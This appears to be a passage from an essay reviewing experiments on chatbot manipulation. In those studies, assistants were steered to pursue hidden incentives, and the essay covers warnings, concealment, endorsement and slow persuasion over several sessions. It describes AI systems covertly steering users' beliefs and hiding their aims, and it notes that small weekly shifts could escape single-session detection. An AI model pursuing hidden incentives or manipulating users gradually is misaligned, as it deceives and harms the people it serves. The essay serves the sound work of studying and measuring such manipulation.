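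The warnings also relied on information that users of a real chatbot wouldn't have. The assistant wrote down its tactic and incentive before each reply, and the interface displayed them. Smith and colleagues had first tried to use a classifier to detect the tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with human annotators was barely better than chance.

Even with warnings on the screen, people showed no resistance in 40.5 percent of their messages. They confronted the assistant about its motives in fewer than 5 percent, and argued with its advice about six times as often as that. People who resisted less moved further towards the assistant's goal, but perhaps only because people who are hard to persuade argue more.

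### What the shift leaves out

A large shift can come from good evidence. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments on political persuasion that Kobi Hackenburg and others published in *Science* in 2025. A chatbot's persuasiveness depended more on how rich its replies were in facts than on the model's size or how closely the replies were tailored to the person. El-Sayed and colleagues would classify persuasion by relevant facts as rational. The adviser's client would point out that whether it is rational depends on which facts the chatbot presents. The shift score would rank an excellent teacher as more dangerous than a clumsy fraudster, and it can't be used to settle this disagreement.

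The score also doesn't measure intent. Experimenters can partly supply the intent by writing the assistant's instructions, whereas the modellers of the crossbow dialogue had to guess what the chatbot expected. Experimenters still have to check that the assistant follows those instructions. In a sample of Shen and colleagues' conversations, human raters scored the pursuit of a hidden incentive at 4.5 out of 5 in the steered groups and 1.4 in the neutral ones.

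The behavioural test of Ward and colleagues guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system still acts the same way. An experimenter could extend it by telling the assistant that the user already fully agrees with the statement. If the assistant then stopped pushing, it had probably been pushing to change that belief. This would be a small change for Shen and colleagues' personalised groups, where the instructions already had a place for the user's initial opinion.

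To measure concealment, researchers can ask people what they think the assistant is trying to do, though the question itself may make them suspicious. Shen and colleagues asked participants how manipulative their assistant had been. Smith and colleagues asked what the assistant was trying to achieve before they revealed its incentive, but they left the answers for later exploration. They do report that people without warnings rated the assistant's good intentions 5.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 among those with warnings, so most of the unwarned group apparently did not recognize its hidden incentive.

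None of the three experiments measured what people believed about how the assistant chose its evidence. This would be easy to test with the finance cards and three new groups. One group would read the six selected cards, as before. Another would read the same six with a note that the experimenters had left out the other six. The third would read all twelve.

Suppose the first group moved 20 points towards the risky fund, the second moved 8, and the third didn't move. About 12 of the 20 points would then depend on people not knowing the selection rule. Comparing the second group with the third, which saw a complete set of cards, would show whether the note had made people too suspicious or not suspicious enough. The same design would work for a physics lesson, where the note should make little difference.

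Of the conditions, researchers have come closest to measuring endorsement. At the end of their experiment, Smith and colleagues revealed the hidden incentive and asked everyone to judge the advice again. Among people who had seen no warnings, the average accuracy rating fell from 4.9 to 3.9 out of 7, and the intention to follow the advice fell from 4.2 to 3.6. Shen and colleagues also revealed the incentive and asked whether it was morally wrong.

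However, neither procedure included a third rating of the belief itself. If the unwarned group's average had dropped from 52.8 back to about 37 after the reveal, that would suggest that informed people rejected the change. If it had stayed near 53, they might have approved of the change or been unable to reverse it. A further question, such as whether they would undo the change if they could, would help distinguish these possibilities.

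This would test the informed later self. To test the informed earlier self, researchers could describe the whole procedure to another group before any conversation and ask whether they would trust the belief it produced. Both tests would need a comparison with an honest tutor who explains her methods, because people who have just heard the word "manipulation" may feel they should object.

### One sitting is not six weeks

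El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps. But all three experiments consisted of a single session. Participants rated their beliefs right after the conversation, and nobody contacted them again to see whether the change had lasted. Shen and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both list this as a limitation.

Other persuasion studies have followed people for longer. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and others, in which conversations with an AI system durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The experiment shows that a belief change can outlast the conversation that produced it, but not what happens when an influencer returns repeatedly.

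A single session could easily miss slow influence. Smith and colleagues calculated that they needed about 130 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations. Without warnings, the belief shifts they measured had a standard deviation of about 25 points. At the same reliability, they would need only about 70 people per group to detect a difference of 12 points, but about 2,500 to detect a difference of 2 points. That is more than twice as many as Akbulut and colleagues had in each group for any one subject. An assistant that moved people by 2 points a week would go undetected in most single-session tests, yet it would have moved them by 12 points after six weeks if the changes added up.

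A better experiment would therefore repeat the conversation every week and record how the belief changes throughout. Some participants would learn the selection rule at the start, some halfway through and some only at the end, and all would rate the belief again a few months later. The experiment would also show whether warnings lose their effect as people get used to them, a concern Smith and colleagues raise.

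Six weeks of covert steering would be hard to justify to an ethics board if it concerned people's savings or loneliness. Claims about invented funds and supplements, like those Akbulut and colleagues used, would carry less risk because nobody can buy these products after the study.
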